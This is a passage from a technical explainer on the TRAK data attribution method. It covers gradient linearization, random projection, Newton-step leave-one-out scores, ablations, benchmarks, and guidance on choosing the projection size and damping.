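Solving for $p$ gives $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$, so the usual classification loss, $-\log p$, equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of a logistic regression with output $f$. This holds for any number of classes, because the log-odds compare the correct class with all the others taken together. Park and colleagues considered splitting a problem with $c$ classes into $c^2$ two-class problems, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require a million of them. Using the log-odds of the correct class avoids the split, but it requires a label for every query as well as for every training example.

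Next, we replace $f$ with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights $\theta^*$:

$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^*)+g(z)^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad g(z)=\nabla f(z;\theta^*)$$

The network is now a linear model whose inputs are the gradients $g(z)$, and fitting it is logistic regression with one input per parameter. If the original training reached a minimum, $\theta^*$ also solves this regression, because the two training losses have the same gradient at $\theta^*$.

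A linear approximation fits the log-odds better than the loss. As $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, the log-odds rise in almost equal steps, from 2.2 to 4.6 to 6.9, while the loss flattens out, falling from 0.105 to 0.010 to 0.001. TRAK therefore linearizes only $f$ and keeps the exact formula for the loss in terms of $f$.

Other tasks need their own output function. For a language model that fills in hidden tokens, Park and colleagues add up the log-odds of those tokens. For CLIP, which matches images with captions, they add the log-odds of picking the right caption for the image to the log-odds of picking the right image for the caption. The method extends to any loss that is convex in the output. The negative slope of the loss then replaces the factor $1-p$ in the formulas below.

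### Projecting the gradients

For 50,000 training examples and a model with 100 million parameters, the gradients take up 20 terabytes at four bytes per number. TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix $P$, which has a row for each parameter and $k$ columns:

$$\phi(z)=P^{\top}g(z)$$

With $k=4{,}000$, the shortened gradients take up 0.8 gigabytes per model, 25,000 times less.

Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that such a projection approximately preserves the dot products between vectors, with an accuracy that depends on $k$. Park and colleagues argue that only the dot products matter. In gradient descent with very small steps, each training example changes the output on a query at a rate proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient. If the gradients stay constant, two sets of gradients with the same dot products lead to the same outputs throughout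 training.

Regression on the shortened gradients is equivalent to the original regression with the weights confined to $k$ random directions around $\theta^*$. Weights confined this way have the form $\theta^*+Pw$, where $w$ has $k$ entries, and moving to them from $\theta^*$ changes the linearized output by $g(z)^{\top}Pw=\phi(z)^{\top}w$.

The matrix $P$ also causes a storage problem. In this example it has 400 billion entries, which take up 1.6 terabytes, 2,000 times as much as the shortened gradients. Generating it in blocks avoids storing it whole, but the processor still has to write each block to memory and read it back, and these transfers limit the speed. Park and colleagues wrote a program for graphics processors that computes each entry from a pseudo-random generator when it is needed, sometimes more than once, and never stores it. Only the gradients and the results then have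 to be moved to or from memory. On their hardware, this was more than 200 times faster than working block by block. The generator's seed determines every entry, so a later run can recreate the same matrix for new queries, whose gradients must be multiplied by the same $P$ as the training gradients.

### Deleting an example with one Newton step

The remaining problem is a logistic regression with $k$ weights. *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) showed how to estimate the effect of single observations on such a model from quantities already computed during fitting, with almost no extra computation.

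Let $w=0$ be the trained weights, $\phi_i$ the projected gradient of training example $i$, $p_i$ the probability of its correct label, and $r_i=p_i(1-p_i)$. The summed training loss has gradient $-\sum_j(1-p_j)\phi_j$, which is zero at the trained weights, and Hessian $A=\sum_j r_j\phi_j\phi_j^{\top}$.

Now delete example $i$. Its term $-(1-p_i)\phi_i$ drops out of the sum, so the remaining gradient is $(1-p_i)\phi_i$, and the Hessian becomes $A-r_i\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$. Newton's method moves the weights by minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient. Taking a single step gives

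$$w_{-i}=-(A-r_i\phi_i\phi_i^{\top})^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

This seems to require a new inverse for each example, but one inverse is enough. Multiplying $A-r_i\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$ by $A^{-1}\phi_i$ gives $(1-h_i)\phi_i$, where $h_i=r_i\,\phi_i^{\top}A^{-1}\phi_i$ is the leverage of the example. The inverse of the changed Hessian times $\phi_i$ must therefore be $A^{-1}\phi_i/(1-h_i)$, which is a case of the Sherman–Morrison formula. Taking the dot product with the query's projected gradient gives the effect on its log-odds:

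$$f(q;\theta^*)-f(q;\theta_{-i})\;\approx\;\frac{\phi(q)^{\top}A^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i)$$

A positive score means that the example raises the log-odds of the query's label, so positive scores again mark helpful examples.

Park and colleagues then drop both the denominator and the weights $r_j$ inside $A$. If $\Phi$ is the $n\times k$ matrix with the projected training gradients as rows, the score from a single model is

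$$\tau_i=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

Multiplying $P$ by a constant does not change this score, because the constant cancels. The probabilities come from the network itself, so TRAK does not need to compute the constant terms of the linearized model.

To see what the simplification does, suppose eight coin tosses give six heads and two tails, and the model has one weight, the log-odds of heads. The best value is $\log(6/2)=1.10$, which gives heads a probability of 0.75. The gradient $\phi$ is 1 for a head and −1 for a tail. The query is another head, and the table compares the true change in its log-odds with the estimates.

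| Toss removed | True difference | Newton formula | Without leverage | TRAK's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A head | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.031 |
| A tail | −0.693 | −0.571 | −0.500 | −0.094 |

The factor $1-p_i$ makes the tail count for more than the head, because the model gave the tail a lower probability. TRAK's formula gives scores with the right signs and in the right order, but they are 5.3 times smaller because it drops the weights $r_i$. Every $r_i$ is 0.1875 here, so dropping them cannot change the order. In a network, the weights differ between examples, so dropping them can change the order too.

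### The same score as an influence function

The influence function leads to the same place. The loss $\log(1+e^{-f})$ has the slope $-(1-p)$ and the second derivative $p(1-p)$ with respect to $f$. The loss gradient of example $i$ is therefore $-(1-p_i)g_i$, and the Gauss-Newton matrix, summed over the training set, is $\sum_j r_j g_jg_j^{\top}$. With the query's log-odds as the output, the influence function estimates the effect of example $i$ as

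$$(1-p_i)\;g(q)^{\top}\Big(\sum_j r_j\,g_jg_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}g_i.$$

Replacing each gradient with its projection gives Pregibon's formula without the leverage term. A single-model TRAK score is therefore a Gauss-Newton influence estimate with projected gradients, no damping, and every $r_j$ set to 1.

With more than two classes, this matrix differs slightly from the one EK-FAC approximates. TRAK's matrix reflects only shifts in probability between the correct class and all the others combined. The Fisher matrix, which EK-FAC estimates by sampling labels, also reflects shifts among the wrong classes.

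In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much error each step adds when a model has fewer parameters than training examples. They proved that the error from linearization can be as large as the influence itself, while the error from the Newton step is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. In one simulation with three classes and 200 parameters, they first used training examples as queries. The middle 90% of the true effects ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 in size, and the middle 90% of the linearized effects from 0.18 to 1.09. The Newton step changed those limits by less than 0.2%.

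Linearization also inflated the effects on unrelated queries, raising their 95th percentile from 0.067 to 0.121. Strong and weak effects grew by similar factors, so the strong ones still stood out. This supports using TRAK to pick out the most influential examples, but not to rank them exactly or to predict the size of an effect. The proofs do not cover most large networks, which have more parameters than training examples. Tong and colleagues also analysed the complete Newton formula instead of TRAK's shorter one, although they found similar behaviour in experiments on CIFAR-10.

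### Averaging over several models

To reduce the noise from random seeds, TRAK trains $M$ models and averages over them:

$$\tau_i=\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m(q)^{\top}(\Phi_m^{\top}\Phi_m)^{-1}\phi_{m,i}\right)\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_{m,i})\right)$$

This is the product of two averages, not the average of the $M$ scores. Suppose two models give 1 and 3 for the first factor and 0.4 and 0.2 for the second. The average of the products is $(0.4+0.6)/2=0.5$, but the product of the averages is $2\times0.3=0.6$. Park and colleagues chose the product of averages mainly for numerical stability, and it also had a higher LDS on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images of CIFAR-10 (0.499 against 0.416). Tong and colleagues point out that the two versions differ by the covariance of the factors, which does not disappear as $M$ grows. This is another reason not to read a TRAK score as the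 size of a change.

Each model trains on its own random subset of the data, usually half of it. Park and colleagues do this mainly to handle duplicates. If a model's output depends on having at least one of two identical images in the training data, deleting either copy from the full set has no effect. When models train on random halves, the other copy is missing half the time, so each copy has an average effect of 0.5, which is the score that gives the best LDS.

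Training on subsets also keeps the factor $1-p_i$ informative. A network trained on all the data may fit a duplicated image so well that $1-p_i$ is almost zero, and both copies then get negligible scores. About a quarter of random halves contain neither copy, and models trained on those will be less sure of the label. Strictly, the leave-one-out formula applies only to examples in a model's own training subset, but Park and colleagues let every model contribute to the scores of all training examples because this worked slightly better.

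Training 100 models is out of the question for many users. One substitute is to take several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, from each run. Park and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 checkpoints in total and $k=4{,}000$:

| Separate training runs | Checkpoints from each run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |

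Five runs thus reached 93% of the LDS of 100 runs while using a twentieth of the training. TRAK still has to compute and project the gradients of all 100 checkpoints, so total compute falls by less than a factor of 20.

Stopping every run early also works to some extent. With 100 models and $k=1{,}000$, the LDS was 0.100 after one epoch, 0.265 after 10 and 0.308 after 25. Both substitutes need access to the training process, so someone who has only the final weights of a published model has to rely on a single-model score or fine-tune several copies.

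### Setting small scores to zero

The last step is soft-thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount $t$, stopping at zero. With $t=1.5$, the scores 3, 1, 0 and −2 become 1.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. This step is based on the assumption that only a few training examples matter for any one query, so most small scores are noise.

Park and colleagues choose the threshold by testing which value gives the best predictions of the outputs of models they have already trained. For CIFAR-10, they keep the same number of nonzero scores for every query. For ImageNet, they keep 1,000 because each class has about 1,300 training images. Thresholding improved the LDS on both datasets but not on the two tasks with two classes. Park and colleagues suggest that each output depends on fewer examples when there are more classes.

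A zero in the final list therefore means that the score fell below the threshold. It doesn't show that the example has no effect. Thresholding also removes real effects that are tiny individually, even if they add up to a large one. The step is better left out for a query that depends slightly on each of very many examples.

### Running it

Park and colleagues maintain a PyTorch library called trak, which takes the model, its checkpoints and the training data. For each checkpoint, the library first computes and projects the gradients of the training set and stores the matrix $\Phi(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$. It then computes and projects the query gradients for each checkpoint and multiplies them by the stored matrix.

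After the first stage, the library never has to compute a training gradient again. For 50,000 examples and $k=4{,}000$, a new query takes one gradient, one projection and 200 million multiplications per checkpoint. EK-FAC, by contrast, needs the full training gradients again for each new batch of queries. However, the library has to store the projected features and the checkpoints, since each new query needs both. With 100 checkpoints of a model with 100 million parameters, at four bytes per number, the features take up 80 gigabytes and the checkpoints take up another 40.

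TRAK's *API reference* lists a default projection dimension of 2,048 and half-precision numbers, which halve the storage. By default, the entries of $P$ are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each checkpoint has its own matrix, so averaging over checkpoints also reduces some of the projection's randomness. Users can restrict the gradients to named parameters. The library includes output functions for image classification, text classification and CLIP. For any other task, the user writes two functions, one to compute the output $f$ and one to compute the slope of the loss with respect to $f$.

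$\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ is a $k \times k$ matrix with at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse if there are fewer than $k$ training examples. Because the default damping is zero, someone who fine-tunes on 1,000 examples has to lower $k$ from its default or add damping.

Installing the fast projection program requires CUDA, Nvidia's software for its graphics processors, and a matching compiler. The basic version runs without them but projects much more slowly. TRAIS-Lab's *dattri*, another PyTorch library, implements both TRAK and influence functions and includes standard benchmark settings, so it is convenient for trying several methods on the same model.

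### What each part contributes

Park and colleagues removed or restored parts of the formula one at a time and measured the LDS on CIFAR-2 with $k=2{,}000$ and no thresholding.

| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK's formula | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With the weights $r_j$ and the leverage denominator | 0.430 |
| With the weights $r_j$ only | 0.403 |
| Without the factor $1-p_i$ | 0.391 |
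| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters most by far. Without it, TRAK is a weighted dot product of gradients, and its LDS falls to that of TracIn, an older method that sums gradient dot products over a model's checkpoints. So curvature is as important to TRAK as to EK-FAC, although TRAK measures it only in a random subspace.

The weights $r_j$ lower the LDS, which is odd because the derivation requires them. Park and colleagues don't explain this, but the reason may be that networks usually fit their training data closely, so most of the weights are tiny. An example with $p=0.9999$ has a weight of about 0.0001, while one with $p=0.5$ has a weight of 0.25, about 2,500 times as much. A few badly fitted examples can then dominate the matrix and leave it close to singular in many of its 2,000 directions. Setting every weight to 1 lets all the examples contribute, which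 probably makes the inverse more stable.

Averaging over models is almost as important as the inverse. Scores from a single model had an LDS of only 0.096 on CIFAR-2, though this still beat the earlier gradient-based methods in the comparison. What we average also matters. When Park and colleagues computed scores for each model and then averaged them, the LDS was 0.499, but it was only 0.120 when they averaged the models' gradient dot products first and then computed one set of scores.

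They also tried replacing the full gradients with the activations that enter the last layer, which amounts to using only that layer's gradients. With 100 models, the results were as follows:

| Task | Full gradients | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.516 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| QNLI | 0.589 | 0.195 |

QNLI is a language task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Restricting the method to the last layer is a common way to save computation, but on these tasks it reduced the LDS by 62% to 71%.

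### The 2023 benchmark

TRAK became widely known through a comparison in which it matched the accuracy of datamodels with far fewer trained models. The comparison's times are in minutes on one A100 graphics processor and include training the models.

| Task | TRAK: models | Minutes | LDS | Datamodels: models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
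| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

The networks were ResNet-9 for the two CIFAR tasks, ResNet-18 for ImageNet and the language model BERT for QNLI. On ImageNet, TRAK took two days and datamodels took a year. With more models, datamodels can become more accurate than TRAK, so the table shows only how much computation TRAK saves at a modest level of accuracy. The two methods do not agree closely on individual examples. On CIFAR-10, the scores of TRAK with 100 models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with those of datamodels, even among the training examples to which datamodels gave a nonzero score.

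The comparison also included influence functions, which had an LDS of 0.037 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.114 on QNLI. These results don't apply to EK-FAC, because the influence baseline used LiSSA, the iterative solver, and only the last layer's gradients. Including more layers made the solver diverge or run out of memory. On CIFAR-10, the baseline also used one model, while TRAK used 20. Using only the last layer or only one model severely lowers TRAK's LDS too. On QNLI, Park and colleagues found that last-layer TRAK and the influence baseline both had an LDS of about 0.19 when averaged over models. Much of the difference in the benchmark therefore comes from the layers and number of models used, rather than from how each method approximates curvature.

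### Tests that remove the top-ranked examples

The LDS uses random subsets, so it gives little evidence about whether the highest-ranked examples are the right ones. Park and colleagues tested this separately by removing those examples and retraining.

The CLIP experiment used 100 image-caption pairs. For each pair, it removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the models. The similarity that the retrained models assigned to the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average, on a scale normalized by the spread of similarities in the dataset. Removing the 400 most similar examples lowered it by only 0.11, so the examples most similar to a pair are evidently not always the ones that most influence the model's output on it. Removing the examples TracIn scored highest had no significant effect.

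The second test measured whether attribution methods could find the training passages that state facts a language model had learned. It used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues had built from short encyclopedia passages, each marked with the facts it states. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, to fill in names removed from these passages. They then tested the methods on facts that the model got right only after fine-tuning.

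TRAK did poorly by this measure. The benchmark scores a method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a passage stating the fact always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.42, well above TracIn's 0.09 but far below BM25's 0.77. BM25 is a keyword search that does not use the model.

Removing passages and fine-tuning again gave the opposite result. For 50 facts that the model had learned, Park and colleagues removed one of three sets of passages from a training set of about 1.56 million:

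| Passages removed | Number | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All passages marked as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The first two sets are almost the same size, so TRAK's advantage over keyword search cannot come from removing more text. TRAK did remove 66% more passages than the third set contains, but the third set should have included all the direct evidence, and the models still got 88% of the facts right without that set.

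Park and colleagues suggest several reasons. The benchmark's labels may contain errors. A model may combine passages, such as one that says the largest pyramid is in Giza and another that says Giza is in Egypt. Or it may learn a pattern of wording, such as calling a person from Bulgaria Bulgarian, and apply it to Korea. mT5 may also have already seen many of the facts in pre-training. In that case, fine-tuning may only have taught it to produce them in this format, and the passages that taught the format need not mention the facts.

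The passage that supports a statement may therefore not be the one that caused a model to make it. Keyword search is better for finding a citation, while TRAK's list is more useful for changing the model's behaviour. But that list was far from complete, since the models still answered about two thirds of the questions correctly after 500 passages per fact were removed.

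## What random projection loses, and how to set its size and damping

On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS rose with the projection dimension $k$, peaked and then fell, even though a larger $k$ loses less information. When they averaged over more models, the peak came at a larger $k$. They suspected that a small $k$ acts as regularization, a known effect of regression on compressed inputs.

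The TRAK paper used a projection dimension $k$ of 4,000 for CIFAR-2, 15,000 for ImageNet and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. Speed did not require $k$ to be this small, since the paper's projection program could handle a $k$ of 80,000 in little extra time.

### Why preserving dot products is not enough

The usual argument for random projection relies on Johnson and Lindenstrauss's result that $n$ vectors can be projected to $k$ dimensions, with $k$ proportional to $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$, while keeping the distance between any two of them within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ of its original value. The required $k$ doesn't depend on the number of model parameters.

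TRAK's scores depend on the gradients only through their dot products. Let $K$ be the matrix of dot products between training gradients, and let $c$ list the dot products of the query gradient with each of them. Apart from the factor $1-p_i$, the scores of all the training examples are

$$c^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

with $\lambda=0$ in TRAK's published formula. A projection that preserved every dot product exactly would therefore preserve every score. But random projection preserves them only approximately, and the inverse can magnify a small error.

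Suppose two training gradients have length 1 and a dot product of 0.99, and the query gradient has dot products of 0.50 and 0.46 with them. The eigenvalues of $K$ are 1.99 and 0.01. If projection changes the 0.99 to 0.98 and nothing else, the smaller eigenvalue doubles to 0.02.

| Dot product of the training gradients | Scores, no damping | Scores, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (exact) | 2.24 and −1.76 | 0.41 and 0.05 |
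| 0.98 (after projection) | 1.24 and −0.76 | 0.40 and 0.06 |

Without damping, a 1% error in one dot product nearly halves the first score. With damping, the scores hardly change.

### Without damping, $k$ has to reach the rank

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, pointed out this gap in the usual argument and worked out how large $k$ has to be. They compared the exact score with the projected one,

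$$g(q)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g(z)\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(q)^{\top}(P^{\top}GP+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where $\phi$ is the projected gradient and $P$ the random matrix. Their first results cover gradients that have no component in directions where $G$ has zero curvature.

Without damping, if $k$ is at least the rank of $G$ (its number of nonzero eigenvalues), a projection with normally distributed entries preserves every score exactly, with probability 1. Such a projection keeps all the curved directions distinct, so it only changes the coordinates, and undamped scores don't depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, doubling every gradient quadruples the curvature and leaves the score unchanged.

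If $k$ is smaller than the rank, the projection sends some curved direction to zero. A gradient along that direction has a positive score with itself but a projected score of zero, so no limit on the relative error can hold for all gradients.

In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is usually close to the number of examples. Preserving the scores exactly would therefore require a $k$ of about 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 million for ImageNet, where the projected curvature matrix alone would take up 5.8 terabytes. Park and colleagues used much smaller values of $k$, so their scores cannot exactly match the unprojected, undamped scores.

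### With damping, the effective dimension matters instead

The effective dimension counts the curvature directions that still matter after damping. If $G$ has eigenvalues $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$, it is

$$d_\lambda=\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}.$$

An eigenvalue far above $\lambda$ adds almost 1 to the sum, one equal to $\lambda$ adds a half, and one far below adds almost nothing. Take a curvature matrix with 100 eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.001:

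| Damping $\lambda$ | From the 100 steep directions | From the 10,000 flat directions | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 909 | 1,008 |
| 0.03 | 97 | 323 | 420 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 99 | 190 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

At $\lambda=0.1$ the rank is still 10,100, but the effective dimension is only 190. The flat directions contribute slightly more than half of that because there are so many of them.

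Hu and colleagues proved that $k$ needs to grow only in proportion to $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$, plus a small term for the probability of failure. The difference between the projected and exact scores is then at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{s_0(q,q)\,s_0(z,z)},$$

where $s_0(q,q)$ is the undamped score of the query gradient with itself, and $s_0(z,z)$ is the same for the training gradient. The proof uses the fact that $\lambda$ makes up most of the damped curvature in very flat directions, both before and after projection, so errors there barely affect the inverse. They also constructed curvature matrices for which a much smaller $k$ fails, so the requirement can't be relaxed in general.

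The error bound is loose for gradients that lie mostly in flat directions. In the example, a gradient of length 1 along a direction with curvature 0.001 has an undamped score of 1,000 with itself, but a damped score of only 9.9 at $\lambda=0.1$. Even with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem allows an error of 10, which is larger than the damped score.

Software for language models often projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, using two small matrices. Hu and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for this case, provided the curvature has K-FAC's Kronecker form. The total length then grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times the length instead of four.

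### Leakage from unseen queries

The gradient of a query from outside the training set usually has a component orthogonal to every training gradient. This component adds nothing to the exact score, with or without damping. But after random projection it is no longer exactly orthogonal to the training gradients, so it adds a random error that Hu and colleagues call leakage.

Suppose the query gradient is orthogonal to the training gradients and all gradients have length 1, so every exact score is zero. After projection to 4,000 numbers, the query's dot product with a training gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{4000}=0.016$ in size. In a flat direction, dividing by a damping of 0.1 turns this into a score of about 0.16.

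Hu and colleagues proved that leakage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, but their guarantee requires $k$ to be on the order of the rank rather than the effective dimension. The guarantee is also weak when damping is light, because the error it allows grows as fast as $1/\lambda^2$. Attributing more queries raises the required $k$ only logarithmically.

### What happened in experiments

Hu and colleagues tested their theory on a logistic regression and a small fully connected network, both trained on MNIST, and on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2. They used the empirical Fisher as the curvature matrix. Each model was trained on 5,000 examples, so the matrix's rank was at most 5,000. They repeated each measurement with five random projections.

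The eigenvalues fell quickly, so the effective dimension was much smaller than the rank at moderate damping. The researchers divided each error by $\sqrt{s_0(q,q)\,s_0(z,z)}$ and tracked the 95th percentile, which began to fall once $k$ was around the effective dimension. Leakage also shrank quickly and, in these models at least, was less of a problem than the theorem allows.

Heavier damping made the projected scores match the exact ones more closely, but the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate damping, so accurate projection did not guarantee good attribution. Very heavy damping makes projection almost harmless because it removes most of the curvature information that projection could distort.

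The researchers therefore recommend first choosing $\lambda$ by measuring the LDS on a small validation set with a large $k$, then setting the final $k$ to a multiple $C$ of the effective dimension at that $\lambda$. In their experiments, a $C$ between 10 and 100 was enough. For the example with an effective dimension of 190, this gives a $k$ between 1,900 and 19,000. The upper end exceeds the rank, so projection saves much only if a small multiple is enough.

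The theory defines accuracy as closeness to the damped influence function, which very flat directions barely affect. But including flatter directions raised the LDS in the ASTRA experiments. Increasing $\lambda$ to allow a smaller $k$ may therefore discard useful signal. Hu and colleagues leave open both this conflict and the question of how projection interacts with EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues.

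### How a small $k$ mixes strong and weak influences

Tong and colleagues analysed projection as well as linearization and the Newton step, again without damping and for models with fewer parameters than training examples. They assumed similar curvature in every direction and compared two extremes, a query identical to the training example and a query independent of the training set.

Let $p$ be the number of parameters, $n$ the number of training examples and $B$ the length of the true parameter vector, which they expect to be much larger than 1 in big models. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the sizes are as follows:

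| Quantity | Identical query | Independent query |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
| Error from linearization | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
| Error from the Newton step | $B^2/n^{1.5}$ | $B/n^{1.5}$ |
| Score after projection | $(B^2/n)(k/p)$ | $(B/n)\sqrt{k/p}$ |

Before projection, strong influences are about $B$ times as large as weak ones, so the two groups remain distinguishable even though linearization can change the exact ranking. Projection multiplies strong scores by $k/p$ and weak ones by $\sqrt{k/p}$, which reduces the ratio to $B\sqrt{k/p}$. To keep the groups distinguishable, $k$ must be much larger than $p/B^2$.

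The two rates differ because an example's score with itself behaves like a squared length, while the dot product of two unrelated gradients is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. Keeping $k$ of $p$ random directions keeps a fraction $k/p$ of the squared length. The dot product shrinks more slowly than the number of terms because fewer terms leave less to cancel.

Tong and colleagues measured the effect in their simulation with 200 parameters. The ratio in the last column is above 1 if at least 95% of the strong scores are larger than 95% of the weak ones.

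| Scores | Identical query, 5th percentile | Independent query, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Before projection | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| $k=150$ | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| $k=100$ | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| $k=50$ | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| $k=20$ | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

When $k$ fell from 100 to 50, the strong scores dropped by a factor of 1.95 and the weak ones by a factor of 1.56, close to the predicted 2 and 1.41. The results also fit the rank theorem, since all four values of $k$ are below the rank of 200. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

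These results probably make projection look worse than it is for large networks. The ResNet-18 that Park and colleagues trained on ImageNet has about 12 million parameters, so their $k$ of 15,000 was about 0.1% of $p$, yet TRAK's scores predicted the outputs of retrained models to some extent. Equal curvature in every direction is the hardest case for projection because no direction can safely be lost, whereas real networks have many flat directions that can be.

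Tong and colleagues also made a preliminary analysis of models with more parameters than examples, adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the matrix invertible, but the scores still shrink at the same two rates under similar assumptions about curvature. Damping therefore doesn't make an extremely small $k$ safe.

Averaging over models helps more. If each of $M$ models has its own random projection, the weak scores partly cancel and shrink by a further factor of $\sqrt{M}$, while the strong ones do not. The condition becomes $Mk \gg p/B^2$, so ten models with $k = 2{,}000$ separate weak scores from strong ones about as well as one model with $k = 20{,}000$. This applies to averaging complete scores, not to TRAK's product of two averages.

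### Why accuracy fell at large $k$

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, traced the fall in TRAK's LDS to insufficient damping. They varied the settings of several attribution methods on MNIST, CIFAR-2 and a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, and computed each LDS from 50 retrained models. TRAK did poorly with a $k$ of 8,192 and little damping, but once they tuned the damping, a larger $k$ gave a higher LDS.

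A simple calculation suggests why. If the projected gradients consisted of independent random numbers, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ would be about $(1-\sqrt{k/n})^2$ times the average eigenvalue. With the 10,000 training images of the full CIFAR-2, this factor is 0.25 at $k=2{,}500$ and 0.01 at $k=8{,}100$. Real gradients aren't independent random numbers, but their matrix also comes close to singular as $k$ approaches $n$, and its inverse then magnifies noise. A small $k$ avoids this problem but discards directions that damping keeps.

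This probably also explains why the best $k$ grew with the number of models. Averaging over models removes some of the noise from an unstable inverse, because that noise differs between models, but it doesn't restore the information that every model loses when $k$ is small.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

The obvious way to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest LDS. This requires retraining models, though the same retrained models can be used for every value. Wang and colleagues looked for a quantity that can be computed from the original model alone.

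They replaced the LDS with a Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size and differentiated it with respect to $\lambda$. They proved that the correlation is still rising with $\lambda$ whenever one quantity exceeds another. The first quantity depends on the outputs of retrained models, but the second does not. With $\hat G=P^{\top}GP$ for the projected curvature, the second is

$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_j=\phi(q)^{\top}(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-j}\,\hat G\,\phi(q).$$

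$\xi$ always lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the damped curvature varies widely across the directions that matter to the query, so that a few flat directions can dominate. It approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is so large that all directions have nearly the same damped curvature. Wang and colleagues average $\xi$ over a set of test examples and choose the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5.

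In the example with 10,100 eigenvalues, suppose the query gradient is typical of the training gradients, so its squared component along each eigenvector equals the eigenvalue. Then $\xi$ is 0.21 at $\lambda=0.01$, 0.51 at $\lambda=0.03$ and 0.95 at $\lambda=0.1$. The rule gives $\lambda=0.03$, where the effective dimension is 420.

The researchers tested the rule in six settings, using both TRAK and an influence function based on the empirical Fisher. The models were logistic regressions and small networks on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and a transformer trained on piano music. The rule's $\lambda$ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases was close to the best value. Setting $\lambda$ instead to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues, such as the median, worked in some settings and failed in others.

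The target of 0.5 is empirical. The proof only shows under what conditions more damping helps, and some of its assumptions don't always hold. Wang and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked in these same six settings, so the settings are not an independent test of it. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, so the exact target matters less. But none of the six models was a text model, and the LDS was the only measure of success.

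### A procedure for choosing $k$ and damping

1. **Start with a large $k$.** *LoRIF* (2026), which describes a projection method for language models, recommends the largest projected dimension that is feasible. For 50,000 examples and a $k$ of 16,384, the projected gradients take up 3.3 gigabytes per model and the curvature matrix 1.1 gigabytes.

2. **Check the scale of the random matrix.** The theory above assumes entries scaled by $1/\sqrt{k}$ and a curvature matrix averaged over examples. *dattri-LLM* (2026), an attribution library, scales its random signs this way. With unscaled entries of 1 and −1 and a sum over $n$ examples, the equivalent damping is $nk$ times larger. A $\lambda$ of 0.001 becomes 200,000 for 50,000 examples and a $k$ of 4,000.

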